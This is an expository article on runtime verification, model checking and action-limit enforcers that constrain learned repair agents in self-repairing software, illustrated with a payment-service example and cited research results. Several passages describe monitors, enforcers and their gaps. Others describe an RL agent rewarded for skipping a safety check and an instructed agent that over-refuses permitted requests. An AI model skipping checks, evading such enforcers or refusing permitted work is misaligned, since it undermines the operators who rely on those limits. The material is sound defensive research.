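# Runtime verification and action limits for software agents that learn to repair systems

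## Software that repairs itself, and what changes when the repairer learns

Self-adaptive software monitors its own operation and changes itself when a part fails or conditions shift. A simple example is a website that detects a failing server and restarts it automatically. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from IBM. In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, called for "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that controls heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. Applications had by then reached tens of millions of lines of code, and IBM argued that the difficulty of running them was becoming the main obstacle to progress in the industry.

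In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) turned the proposal into a design for systems that would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves. Healing mattered because a serious fault could occupy a team of programmers for weeks. In their sketch, a diagnosis component analyses log files, matches its finding to a known patch, installs the patch and retests. If no patch fits, it alerts a programmer. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually. Automated functions would at first only collect information for administrators, then advise them, and eventually make and act on lower-level decisions.

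### Two systems and a loop

The textbook *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, 2020) divides any self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system does the work users want, such as taking payments. The managing system observes the managed system and adapts it to meet goals people have set, such as a maximum failure rate. Kephart and Chess called much the same two parts the "managed element" and the "autonomic manager".

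The managing system usually runs a MAPE-K loop, named after its four stages and the knowledge they share. Monitor gathers telemetry: logs (lines of text that programs write as they run), metrics (numbers such as error rates) and traces (records of one request's path through several services). Analyse determines whether something is wrong and, if so, what. Plan picks a response, and Execute carries it out. Knowledge includes the goals, a model of the managed system and a history of past repairs. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) dates MAPE-K to a 2005 IBM document, though a diagram in the 2003 article already shows all five parts.

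### A payment service with four replicas

Suppose a shop runs its payment service as four replicas, identical copies of one program, any of which can take a payment. The shop needs at least two replicas serving at all times. Replica 4 has developed a fault and fails many payments, so it does not count as serving. A restart takes a replica out of service for 60 seconds, and at most one other replica can crash in that time.

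Restarting replica 4 leaves three healthy replicas. If one of them crashes, two remain and the shop still meets its requirement. Restarting replica 2 by mistake leaves only replicas 1 and 3, and a single crash then leaves one. A restart may therefore begin only when at least three other replicas are serving. An action limit is a condition like this, which every repair action must meet, whoever chose it.

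A loop with written rules handles the fault as follows. Monitor records each replica's error rate every ten seconds. Analyse applies a threshold, such as more than 5% of payments failing for two minutes, and flags replica 4. Plan looks up the response to that symptom, which is a restart, and confirms that the other three replicas are serving. Execute stops new payments from reaching replica 4, waits for those in progress to finish, and then restarts the replica. Weyns calls this idle condition a quiescent state and notes that getting a system into one without losing messages is difficult in general. A minute after the restart, the error rate is back to normal. If two restarts don't fix the fault, a final rule pages an engineer.

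An engineer can read those rules in an afternoon and list everything the loop could do. But the rules cover only one symptom and one fix. If somebody had pushed a bad setting to replica 4, the same fault would return after each restart.

A repair agent is a learned program, often built on a language model, that diagnoses faults and proposes or takes repairs. If one takes over analysis and planning, Monitor passes it the raw log lines as well as the error rates. The agent finds repeated messages about waiting for a database connection and links them to a change someone made to replica 4's connection settings twenty minutes earlier. It compares a restart, a rollback (putting the old settings back) and a traffic shift (sending payments elsewhere), and chooses to roll back and then restart. Execute works as before. TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* draws the same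 contrast between older tools, which trigger a fixed procedure when a given alert fires, and agents, which select an action based on the current state of the system.

That repair is better than any the rules could produce. But given slightly different log lines, the same agent might blame the database and restart all four replicas, or blame replica 2 because its logs happen to be full of retries. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, says in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that mistaking correlation for cause is a known weakness of language models in this work. There is also no list of rules that an engineer could check beforehand to exclude such a choice.

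### Where learning enters

Learning can enter the loop in at least four places, and they differ in how visible the change is to the people responsible.

Diagnosis is the oldest of them. Kephart and Chess had already suggested using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of causes and symptoms. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys newer methods in which language models turn free-form logs into structured records and detect anomalies from the context of a message. A diagnostic error can lead to the wrong repair, and in the payment service it can also corrupt the count of healthy replicas, on which the action limit depends.

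Software can also learn which action to choose. Weyns's textbook covers an example that also predates language models, a cloud controller that learns and improves its own rules for adding and removing servers.

A newer approach is to store what an agent learns in its instructions, the written text that gives a language model its task, its constraints and often some examples. Li and colleagues describe agents that analyse their failures and store successful episodes as reusable "skills". The model stays the same, but the agent may handle replica 4 differently next month because its notes have changed.

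The last thing that learning can change is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A change in the weights leaves no text for an engineer to read. The company ResolveAI announced a diagnosis model called SRE-1 in November 2026. According to the company's account in Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, it trained the model using only reinforcement learning, with a final run of 7.4 days on up to 512 processors.

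*POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these in one research system. In its running example, a web service's response time reaches 900 milliseconds, above a critical threshold of 750. A small controller with fixed rules immediately lowers the quality of the service to 70%. Once the crisis has passed, a language model looks up similar episodes, hypothesizes that the service needs another server, and uses a predictive model to estimate the effect of adding one. A verifier then accepts or rejects the plan against fixed constraints, such as a maximum of three servers. Over a longer period, a "meta-learner" analyzes past adaptations and revises the policies that the other parts follow. On one of two research test systems, POLARIS cut median response time by 27.3% and disruptive switches by 87.1% compared with an existing method. Pandey and colleagues call the evaluation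 preliminary, and these performance figures don't show how many bad plans the verifier caught or missed.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner observes a situation at each step, picks an action according to its policy (the rule, learned or written, that maps situations to actions) and receives a number, the reward. Training changes the policy to raise the expected total reward, commonly written E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The learner has to try actions to find out what they earn. Because it maximises an expected total, it will accept a rare disaster if the average reward is high enough. Suppose a repair earns 8 points if the agent first confirms that three other replicas are serving, and 10 if it skips the check and finishes sooner, but skipping causes an outage once in a hundred repairs,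 which loses 100 points. Skipping averages 9 points and checking averages 8, so RL favours skipping. A penalty above 200 points would make it favour checking, but whoever sets the penalty has to know that it must be that high.

### What repair agents may do in late 2026

Most of the repair agents that companies described in the second half of 2026 investigate a problem and propose a fix, which a person then applies. These agents are advisers on the path that Kephart and Chess laid out. The DevOps Agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS) reads firewall logs, network routes and recent configuration changes, names a root cause and presents a plan for review, according to Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026). AWS made a successor, Ops Agent, generally available in December. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent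 at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that it can "help investigate and resolve issues", which leaves unclear who applies the fix. New Relic's agent for Kubernetes, the widely used software for running replicated services, runs more than 90 diagnostic detectors and writes repair code, which engineers review and execute, according to DQ Channels' *New Relic Autopilot Kubernetes Agent targets complex cluster incidents*.

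Some companies have automated every step of a repair up to the decision to ship it. At Snowflake, a data company, an agent investigates every monitored failure in the internal team's data pipelines and, in under 16 minutes on average, opens a pull request, a proposed code change that a person must accept before it ships. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that take an alert as far as an open pull request without routine human intervention.

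A smaller group of firms say that their agents change running systems unattended. Itiel Shwartz, co-founder of the vendor Komodor, told TechTarget that its product solves "something like 30% of the cases" alone and only informs a human. ResolveAI says that its on-call agent closes the alerts it can and escalates the rest. The consultancy Thoughtworks goes furthest. Its *Decision models and the possibility of NoOps* (2026) recounts a decision in September to handle every request and incident with one pattern, "auto-heal or escalate", in which people no longer intervene in individual tasks. All three firms sell this kind of automation, and the share of cases closed doesn't measure how often a repair made matters worse. Their accounts do show that unattended repair has moved beyond research proposals, though it is probably still the exception. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*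 reports that most organisations using any sort of AI agent have people check each step.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Operators who let an agent act unattended will want some assurance that the two-replica requirement will be met. Engineers use the word "guarantee" for at least four different kinds of assurance.

The strongest guarantee is that the limit is never broken while the stated assumptions hold. The restart condition worked out above gives this guarantee as long as at most one other replica crashes during the minute and the count of serving replicas is correct.

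Under a probabilistic guarantee, the limit holds with at least a stated probability. Instead of assuming at most one crash, we can assume that each healthy replica has a chance p of crashing during the minute, independently of the others. Restarting replica 4 then breaks the requirement only if two or three of the remaining three crash, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is 1%, that is about 0.03%, so the limit holds with probability 99.97%. Replicas that share a database may crash together, so the true probability could be lower. The probability also depends on the period covered. Over a thousand such repairs, the chance of never breaking the limit falls to about 74%. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, made a similar calculation in the speech that ITWeb reports. He said that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a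 mistake (the exact figure is nearer 37%).

A guarantee on average is weaker still. The shop might require that the service average no more than one minute a month with fewer than two replicas. A one-minute outage every month would meet this requirement, and so would a one-hour outage every five years, though customers would experience them very differently.

The remaining kind concerns recovery. If a repair goes wrong, the system returns to an acceptable state within a stated time. The system can restore old settings in seconds, but it is harder to win back a customer who gave up and bought elsewhere.

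Researchers and engineers have tried six broad ways to keep repair agents within limits: checking a model of the system before each repair, enforcing limits as actions execute, restricting the learner to actions calculated to be safe, making repairs reversible, training the agent to stay within a risk limit, and leaving changes to people. Each offers at least one of the four guarantees.

Much of the theory behind self-repairing software was developed for repairers whose workings an engineer could inspect. For example, an engineer might prove that a rule-based repair loop never restarts two replicas at once, because its only restart rule handles one replica and then waits. That proof is about the loop's planner, so it no longer applies once a repair agent replaces the planner. A separate component could instead count the serving replicas before any restart and block the restart if there are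 fewer than three besides the target. This guarantee doesn't depend on the planner, so it also holds for the agent, provided that the count is right.

The probabilistic guarantee falls in between. The 99.97% figure was calculated on the assumption that the repairer restarts the faulty replica. If it picks a healthy one in 5% of cases, the chance of breaking the limit rises from about 0.03% to about 0.13% per repair, and that 5% may change whenever the agent learns. Testing beforehand can only reduce this uncertainty, since Kephart and Chess already thought it "virtually impossible" to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones. Weyns's model also allows the managing system to change while it runs, but people trigger those changes, whereas a component like the meta-learner in POLARIS makes them itself. Anyone relying on a guarantee therefore has to check whether it depended on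 knowing how the repairer decides.

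## The case for checking a model of the system before each repair

Some action limits, such as the shop's limit on restarts, need only a count of the serving replicas. But the shop also cares how likely the payment service is to recover once a repair begins, and how many payments will fail in the meantime. Predicting this requires a model of how the system behaves.

Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, argue that a self-adaptive system with strict requirements needs evidence for every change it makes to itself. Some of that evidence has to come after deployment, because failure rates and workloads become known only in operation. They therefore do part of the proof while the system runs. The managing system keeps a probabilistic model of the managed system and updates it from telemetry. It uses the model to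 calculate whether each change it could make would meet the requirements, and it carries out only a change that passes. Researchers call this quantitative verification at runtime.

The approach suits learned repair agents because the calculation evaluates only the proposed repair, not the agent's reasoning. If an agent misreads the logs and proposes restarting all four replicas, the model will show the service going down, even if the agent's diagnosis is persuasive. The calculation also covers several future steps, so it can reveal that a plan is harmful even when each step looks harmless.

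### From a Markov chain to a yes or no

The usual model is a discrete-time Markov chain. It consists of a finite set of states and, for each pair of states, the probability that the system moves from the first to the second in a single step. The probabilities of leaving a state or staying in it add up to 1. They depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

Suppose the shop now allows replica 4 up to three restarts before the loop pages an engineer. The chain has five states: three restarts left, two left, one left, recovered, and engineer paged. Each restart has probability p of clearing the fault, which moves the chain to "recovered". Otherwise the chain moves to the state with one fewer restart left, or to "engineer paged" after the third failure.

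Engineers write the requirement in a probabilistic temporal logic, a notation for stating how likely a sequence of events is. In the logic PCTL, P≥0.99 [F recovered] means that the system eventually reaches the recovered state with probability at least 0.99. Replacing F ("eventually") with G ("always") suits a requirement such as keeping at least two replicas serving.

A model checker is a program that determines whether a model meets such a requirement. For this one it assigns each state an unknown, the probability of eventually recovering from there. The unknown is 1 for "recovered" and 0 for "engineer paged". For every other state it equals the average of the unknowns one step later, weighted by the probabilities of those steps. Writing x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the states with one, two and three restarts left:

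x₁ = p
x₂ = p + (1 − p)x₁
x₃ = p + (1 − p)x₂

Substituting each line into the next gives x₃ = 1 − (1 − p)³, the chance that at least one of the three restarts succeeds. PRISM, the checker that Calinescu and his co-authors use, solves the same kind of equations for chains too large to solve by hand.

The recovery probability reaches 0.99 only if p is at least about 0.785. In the shop's records, 18 of the last 20 restarts cleared the fault, which suggests that p is 0.9. The recovery probability is then 0.999, so the plan passes.

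Twenty restarts is a small sample, though. A cautious engineer would use the one-sided 95% lower bound, the value of p below which a result as good as 18 out of 20 would occur less than 5% of the time. That bound is about 0.717, which gives a recovery probability of only 0.977, so the plan fails. With the same records and the same chain, whether the plan passes can therefore depend on how the engineer treats uncertainty about p. More data would settle the question. With 36 successes in 40, the same success rate, the lower bound rises to about 0.786 and the plan just passes.

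### Getting an answer while the service is failing

A ten-minute check is of little use during an outage that stops customers from paying. Chains also grow quickly. If each of ten replicas can be healthy, faulty or restarting, the system has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible states, and the checker may have to repeat the calculation for each repair option. Engineers have two main ways to avoid this delay.

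One approach is to do the algebra in advance and leave the uncertain numbers as letters. A program can derive an expression such as 1 − (1 − p)³ before the system goes live, and at runtime the repair loop only has to insert the latest estimate of p, which takes almost no time. If the Markov chain contains cycles, the result is a ratio of two polynomials. These expressions can become unmanageably long when there are many letters. They also hold only for the chain they came from, so adding another replica or a new kind of repair usually means deriving them again.

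The other way is statistical model checking, which replaces the equations with simulation. The checker runs the model many times with random outcomes and counts how often the requirement holds. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) uses this method because exhaustive checking is too demanding for systems with little time or computing power. The designer picks an accuracy ε and a confidence level 1 − α, which determine the number of runs. One standard formula, the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, gives this number as ln(2/α) / (2ε²). An estimate within 0.01 of the true value at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 runs, however many states the model has.

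Strict requirements take more simulation runs to check. If the simulations put the recovery probability at 0.999, give or take 0.01, the true value could be 0.989, so the shop still doesn't know whether it has reached 0.99. Halving the margin to 0.005 would show that it has, but raises the number of runs to about 74,000. Uppaal-SMC, the tool that Weyns and Iftikhar use, reduces the number of runs by stopping as soon as the estimate is precise enough. They point out that simulation never gives a 100% guarantee, and they leave rare events out of their study. That omission matters for repairs because the outcome an operator fears most may hardly ever appear in a simulation.

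### ActivFORMS and ENTRUST

ActivFORMS and ENTRUST, the method that Calinescu and his co-authors propose, verify the repair loop as well as the options it considers, because a correct calculation is no use if the loop fails to act on it. In both, engineers model the four stages of the loop as timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. Before deployment, a model checker tests these diagrams against a list of properties. ENTRUST has nine generic properties, including that the loop never gets stuck and that it eventually carries out every plan it assembles.

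Ordinarily, a programmer would then turn the diagrams into code and might introduce mistakes. Both methods avoid this step by having an engine execute the verified diagrams directly. The proofs hold for the running loop if the engine is correct, and both groups rely on extensive testing to check that it is. The proofs also cover only the situations that the engineers simulated during verification. Weyns and Iftikhar state such conditions for each stage of their method.

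Weyns and Iftikhar tried ActivFORMS on DeltaIoT, a network of 15 battery-powered sensors at KU Leuven. The sensors control access to laboratories, detect whether rooms are occupied and measure temperature, and those far from the central gateway pass their data through others. Weyns and Iftikhar compared ActivFORMS with an existing self-adaptive method and with a conservative approach based on current practice, and concluded that ActivFORMS met its goals efficiently. Because the network is a real installation, the trial tested the models against actual conditions to some extent. The method assumes that the surroundings change much more slowly than the loop can adapt, which is doubtful for a payment service during an outage.

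ENTRUST adds a written justification. In industries such as nuclear energy and air traffic control, developers often have to supply an assurance case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Part of the evidence for a self-adaptive system is not yet available when developers write the argument, so ENTRUST leaves marked gaps for it. Each time the system reconfigures itself, the loop fills the gaps with the new verification results and stores that version of the argument. An auditor can later look up the justification for a given change, and in a supervised system an operator can read the argument before approving a major change.

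Calinescu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. One was an underwater vehicle with three sensors. For every 10 metres travelled, it had to take at least 20 accurate measurements, and its sensors could use no more than 120 joules. The possible sensor combinations and 21 speeds gave 147 configurations. When sensor 3 slowed from four measurements a second to one, the loop checked all 147, discarded those that broke either limit and chose the one that needed the fewest resources from the rest. It switched sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off, and raised the speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second. Without the change, the vehicle would have taken 13 measurements per 10 metres.

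The other system carried out currency trades through six outside services, each available from two providers, which made 64 configurations. One requirement was that at least 90% of trading workflows finish successfully (P≥0.9 [F done]). When the reliability of one provider of market data fell from 0.976 to 0.9, the loop switched to a competitor with a reliability of 0.995. That left some reliability to spare, so the loop also moved another service to a faster but slightly less reliable provider. Separate rules for each service would probably have missed this trade-off.

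If the loop found no acceptable configuration within two seconds, it used a fallback in which the vehicle stopped or the trading system placed no orders. The engineers could prove before deployment that the loop would always use the fallback when it ran out of time, because that depends only on the loop. In further tests with three to six sensors and randomly chosen energy costs, ENTRUST found an acceptable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle. These tests are good evidence that the loop chooses correctly when its model is right, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the model is wrong, because Calinescu and colleagues also built the simulated systems and knew how they behaved.

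In both methods, a repair agent could replace the verified planner. The proofs about planning would no longer apply, but the method could still check each configuration.

### Letting a learner propose and a model checker decide

Cámara, Muccini and Vaidhyanathan tested an arrangement of this kind in *Quantitative Verification-Aided Machine Learning* (2020). Their system manages sensors for a science fair that draws about 25,000 visitors to L'Aquila, Italy. The battery-powered sensors track free spaces in two car parks and three venues. The software can organise them with no central controller, one central controller or several local controllers. It has to keep energy use below 10 joules and traffic between 2,500 and 3,000 messages in each planning period.

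Every minute, a reinforcement learner proposes one of the three arrangements using Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated reward for each action in each situation. Neural networks forecast how the sensors will behave over the next ten minutes. PRISM uses the forecast to calculate the expected energy and traffic under the proposed arrangement, using a continuous-time Markov chain, in which changes happen at certain rates instead of in fixed time steps. If the result is within the limits, the system adopts the proposal and the learner receives a reward. Otherwise, the learner receives a penalty and has to propose again. This check lets the learner find out that a proposal is bad without the system having to try it.

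The table shows the results of simulating 24 hours. Utility combines the energy and traffic saved with penalties for exceeding the limits.

| Method | Utility | Traffic too high | Traffic too low | Energy too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner and model checker | 355.24 | 17 | 6 | 2 |
| Learner alone | 272.98 | 18 | 7 | 8 |
| Model checker alone | 218.43 | 26 | 3 | 25 |
| Several local controllers | 186.89 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
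| One central controller | 158.11 | 14 | 8 | 104 |
| No central controller | 61.11 | 5 | 20 | 143 |

The combination had the highest utility. Cámara and colleagues report a 39% advantage over the learner alone, but the totals in their results give about 30%. Checking a proposal took close to a second, and a whole decision took about two seconds on average. That would be fast enough for the payment service, where a restart alone takes a minute.

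The safety improvement is more modest. The checker cut energy violations from eight to two but barely changed the number of traffic violations, and 25 violations of all kinds remained. One likely reason that so many remained, even though the checker screens every decision, is that it calculates from forecasts, which Cámara and colleagues assume are accurate enough. They also describe no fallback for when all three arrangements fail the check, although the checker sometimes rejected as many as six proposals in one round. ENTRUST's fallback would suit this case. The model checker alone did worse than the learner alone, which suggests that feedback from experience made up for some of the model's errors.

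### Modelling the agent as well as the system

So far the model has described only the managed system, but a repair agent also makes mistakes. In the payment example, it mistakenly picks a healthy replica in 5% of cases. This rate has to be measured by observing the agent at work, because nobody can determine it from a language model's weights.

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns a Markov chain of the agent's own behaviour. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety, and each combination of answers becomes a state. For a household robot, the questions might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The developers then record the agent at work and count how often it moves between states. In one of the paper's examples, 31 of 184 moves from a state with the stove off led to one with the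 stove on, so the chain gives that step a probability of 16.85%.

A step that the agent never took during recording may still be possible. ProbGuard can account for this by adding one imaginary observation of every step the expert considers possible. If a repair agent restarted the correct replica in all 30 recorded cases, and the only alternative was to restart a wrong one, the mistake would have a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%, in the chain.

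While the agent works, ProbGuard identifies its current state and looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from there. If the probability is below a threshold, ProbGuard either ends the task or adds a warning to the agent's instructions and lets it reconsider. Solving the chain from scratch took 430 milliseconds on average. Because the chain is fixed, ProbGuard can calculate the probability for every state beforehand, which cuts the delay to less than 50 milliseconds.

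In simulated household tasks, an agent running on the language model GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely 40.63% of the time without monitoring and completed 59.38% of its tasks. With the monitor's threshold at 0.9, ending the task at each alarm reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of its tasks. Warning the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.07%, and it completed 47.74% of its tasks. An operator of repair agents would face the same choice between ending the task and warning the agent, but abandoning a repair would also leave the original fault in place.

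Wang and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to a driving simulator whose software uses neural networks and hand-written rules. It gave a warning before every violation, in one scenario 38.66 seconds ahead. That figure comes from a threshold of 0.7, however, at which it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms and the longest warning was 15.84 seconds, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation, which is too late for a car to do much.

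ProbGuard built its chains from only 30 recordings per scenario or task. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the probabilities to within 0.1 at 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 recordings for driving, and at least 530 for the household tasks under a stricter standard. They accept this shortfall and present the results as a test of whether the method is useful with a realistic amount of data. ProbGuard is therefore better understood as an early-warning system than as a source of guarantees. It also records the agent only before deployment, so a later update to the agent's policy could make the chain outdated.

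### What if the model is wrong?

Every result above depends on a model. Weyns and Iftikhar, who build these systems, write that the choice of adaptation "is only as good as the runtime models" behind it, and they also recommend testing the finished system.

Part of the answer is to keep the numbers current. ENTRUST re-estimates its probabilities from sensor data while the system runs. Weyns and Iftikhar suggest a simple Bayesian learner, which starts with a rough estimate and adjusts it with each observation. If the shop starts by treating all values of p as equally likely, 18 successes in 20 restarts give an estimate of 19/22, or 0.864, and the restart plan passes. Three more restarts that all failed would lower the estimate to 19/25, or 0.76. The recovery probability would then drop to 0.986, and the loop would stop relying on restarts.

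That works because the record is short. After 900 successes in 1,000 restarts, it would take nearly 150 consecutive failures to bring the estimate below 0.785. The shop could count only the most recent restarts, but a service that rarely fails has few of those, so the margin of error would again be wide.

When probabilities are not known precisely, the engineer can give the checker a range for each one instead of a single value. The checker then finds the combination of values within those ranges that produces the worst result. If that combination meets the requirement, so does every other combination in those ranges. The lower bound of 0.717 was a simple case of this method. An engineer can also add a margin, for example by requiring 0.999 from the model when the service needs 0.99. Both precautions block some repairs that would have worked, much as ProbGuard's stricter thresholds raised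 alarms on safe drives.

Neither a stricter requirement nor more data helps much if the chain has the wrong structure. The formula 1 − (1 − p)³ assumes that each restart is as likely to work as the first. Suppose that nine faults in ten disappear after one restart, and the tenth comes from a bad setting that no number of restarts will fix. The records will show a success rate of 0.9 for first restarts, and the model will predict recovery with probability 0.999, when the true probability is 0.9. The plan would meet even the stricter requirement of 0.999, and more data on first restarts would only make the engineer more confident in it.

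A better chain would fix this by using a separate probability for each attempt or separate states for different kinds of fault. But if 18 of 20 faults clear at the first restart, the records contain only two cases for estimating whether a second will work. ProbGuard has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues note that its statistical bounds don't cover errors from a poor choice of states.

Supporters of runtime verification can fairly reply that repairing a system without a model also relies on assumptions. An engineer or agent who orders a third restart believes it may work, usually without writing down how likely that is. A model records this belief, so after a failed repair someone can find the wrong estimate or missing state that caused the failure. This is a good reason to use a model, but a particular model may still be too inaccurate to justify an unattended repair.

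A repair agent that writes its own commands can propose a change that nobody has modelled. These test systems didn't have that difficulty. The underwater vehicle had 147 configurations, the trading system 64 and the science fair three, and Weyns and Iftikhar assume that the set of possible configurations is limited. The safe response to an unmodelled proposal is to refuse it or send it to a person. In the payment service, the agent's best idea was to roll back replica 4's connection settings. Under that rule, it could have done so on its own only if an engineer had already modelled the rollback.

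## The case for enforcing limits where repairs are carried out

A model checker needs a prediction of what a repair will do, so it cannot approve a repair that nobody has modelled. Many action limits don't need a prediction, because just before the repair takes effect a program can look up the relevant facts, such as how many replicas are serving or whether an engineer has approved the change.

A runtime checker is a component that checks a running system's behaviour against a formal requirement. An enforcer is a runtime checker that can also block, replace or delay an action before it takes effect. Suppose an enforcer holds the only credentials for restarting, reconfiguring or rerouting the payment service, and the repair agent can only send it requests. The limit on restarts then holds whatever the agent's reasons for asking, even if the agent received an update the night before. The shop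 has to trust the enforcer, the restart count and the written limit, but not the agent's reasoning.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) compares enforcing limits where repairs are carried out to the way databases make programs use the query language SQL instead of writing to raw memory. The argument works only if the enforcer is small enough for people to get right and there is no way around it.

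### What a checker can decide before the run is over

An enforcer has to make decisions during a repair, when it has seen only the beginning of the run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses four verdicts for this situation. Two are final: the requirement has been satisfied or violated, and nothing later in the run can change that. If the outcome is still open, the checker uses the other two to report whether the requirement would be met or unmet if the run stopped now.

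If the shop requires the agent to page an engineer at least once, a single page permanently satisfies the requirement. One restart with too few replicas serving permanently violates the limit on restarts, but no number of correct restarts permanently satisfies it, because the next one may be wrong. A third requirement might be that every replica taken out of traffic eventually gets its traffic back. This requirement is unmet while a replica is out, but the agent can still meet it.

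The restart limit is a safety property. Every violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment, and later actions cannot undo it, so an enforcer can prevent violations by refusing any action that would cause one. Xiao and colleagues take this idea from Fred Schneider, who in 2000 described monitors that halt a program at its first forbidden action.

The requirement that traffic eventually be restored is a liveness property, which means that something must happen at some point. Any unfinished run could still meet this requirement, so blocking an action never helps to enforce it. An enforcer that refused every request would keep to the restart limit, but replica 4 would never be repaired.

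Adding a deadline solves part of the problem. "Restore traffic within five minutes" is a safety property, since any violation occurs at a definite time. But refusing requests won't prevent that violation if the agent does nothing, so the enforcer needs the power to restore the traffic itself. ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues built, takes a milder approach. A rule can require a particular next action from the agent, and ContrAgent then rejects any other. If the agent stops, ContrAgent reminds it of its unmet obligations and, if it still does nothing, records a failure.

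### An automaton for the restart rule

ContrAgent treats each rule as a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with a table that gives the next state for every event. Suppose the shop adds a rule that there may be no second restart until the first replica passes its health check, a short test of whether it can handle requests. Three states are enough:

| Current state | A restart begins | The restarted replica passes its check | Any other event |
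|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Waiting | Ready | Ready |
| Waiting | Violated | Ready | Waiting |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Before each command runs, the enforcer looks up the state that would follow. If that state is Violated, the enforcer refuses the command and stays in its current state. Suppose the agent restarts replica 4 and, twenty seconds later, asks to restart replica 2. The first command moves the automaton from Ready to Waiting. The second would move it to Violated, so the enforcer refuses. Once replica 4 passes its check, the automaton returns to Ready and the agent can ask again, though the request must still meet the limit on serving replicas.

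The enforcer must also record which replica it is waiting for, or a routine pass by replica 1 would lift the block. An engineer could create a separate Waiting state for each replica, making six states in all. ContrAgent can instead store the replica's name outside the automaton and give the automaton only a yes-or-no value for whether the names match. The automaton stays small, and the time per check doesn't grow with the length of the run.

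Under this rule, if replica 4 never passes its check, the enforcer will refuse every later restart, including the second attempt on replica 4 that the shop's plan of up to three restarts relied on. The shop could exempt the replica that is already down, or page an engineer after a few minutes. Both changes are easy, but the shop has to anticipate the problem before the outage.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and hotels, in which written procedures permit some requests and forbid others. An agent running on the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of the permitted requests but correctly blocked only 32% of the forbidden ones. Putting the procedures in its instructions raised the share of forbidden requests blocked to 94%, but the agent became too cautious and completed only 64% of the permitted ones.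 With ContrAgent, it completed 90% of the permitted requests and blocked 98% of the forbidden ones. ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds to a median task time of 1.96 seconds. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the share of forbidden requests blocked fell to 45% with instructions alone but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

The comparison between models supports the claim that an enforced limit holds no matter how poor the agent is. However, Xiao and colleagues derived their rules from the same procedures the benchmark uses to mark answers, so the test covers only the case where the written limits are complete. Xiao and Liu also work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of Sponsio's software.

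### Enforcement inside the MAPE-K loop

Bonfanti, Riccobene and Scandurra (2025), in *A component framework for the runtime enforcement of safety properties*, put an enforcer around two medical devices. The enforcer can filter what goes into and comes out of a device, or it can run a MAPE-K loop that monitors the device's internal state and corrects it.

The limits are written as an Abstract State Machine, a model made up of data and if-then rules that all apply at once in each step. The model reads much like pseudocode, and the enforcer executes it alongside the real system. Conditions called invariants must hold in every state. When an input arrives, the enforcer tries it on the model first. If an invariant fails, the model returns to its previous state and the real system never receives the input.

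One device was a ventilator developed during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a setting for how long a patient may go without starting a breath before the machine takes over. If a user sets this to less than 10 seconds or more than 60, the enforcer prevents ventilation from starting. During ventilation, if the patient no longer breathes unaided and the ventilator's own controller misses this, the enforcer switches the machine to the mode that breathes for the patient. The other device was a pill dispenser. In one run the patient took a tablet 16 minutes late, and the enforcer cancelled the next medicine because the two doses would have been too close together.

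Filtering and correcting offer different guarantees. Filtering refuses an unsafe setting before it takes effect, whereas the correcting loop intervenes only after the patient has stopped breathing. Bonfanti and colleagues allow the system to enter an unsafe state briefly as long as the enforcer brings it back, so their approach guarantees recovery. That guarantee depends on the enforcer acting quickly. When it intervened, the enforcer accounted for about 90% of the running time, including 126 of 140 milliseconds in the test with the patient who stopped breathing. Bonfanti and colleagues attribute this to the software that executes the model, which its developers built to test designs and didn't optimise for speed.

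The pill dispenser can pause while the enforcer computes its response, but a ventilator has to keep running, so a violation may occur before the enforcer has finished. Payments also keep arriving at the payment service, but a restart command can wait a fifth of a second, so delays of this size would matter little there. Bonfanti and colleagues tested only a few scenarios, which they wrote themselves. Neither device had a learned component, and the researchers leave AI-based systems to future work.

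### Rules for agents that run on language models

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language for limiting what language-model agents do. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. The shop's limit on restarts could look like this:

```
rule @keep_two_serving
trigger Restart
check !three_others_serving
enforce stop
end
```

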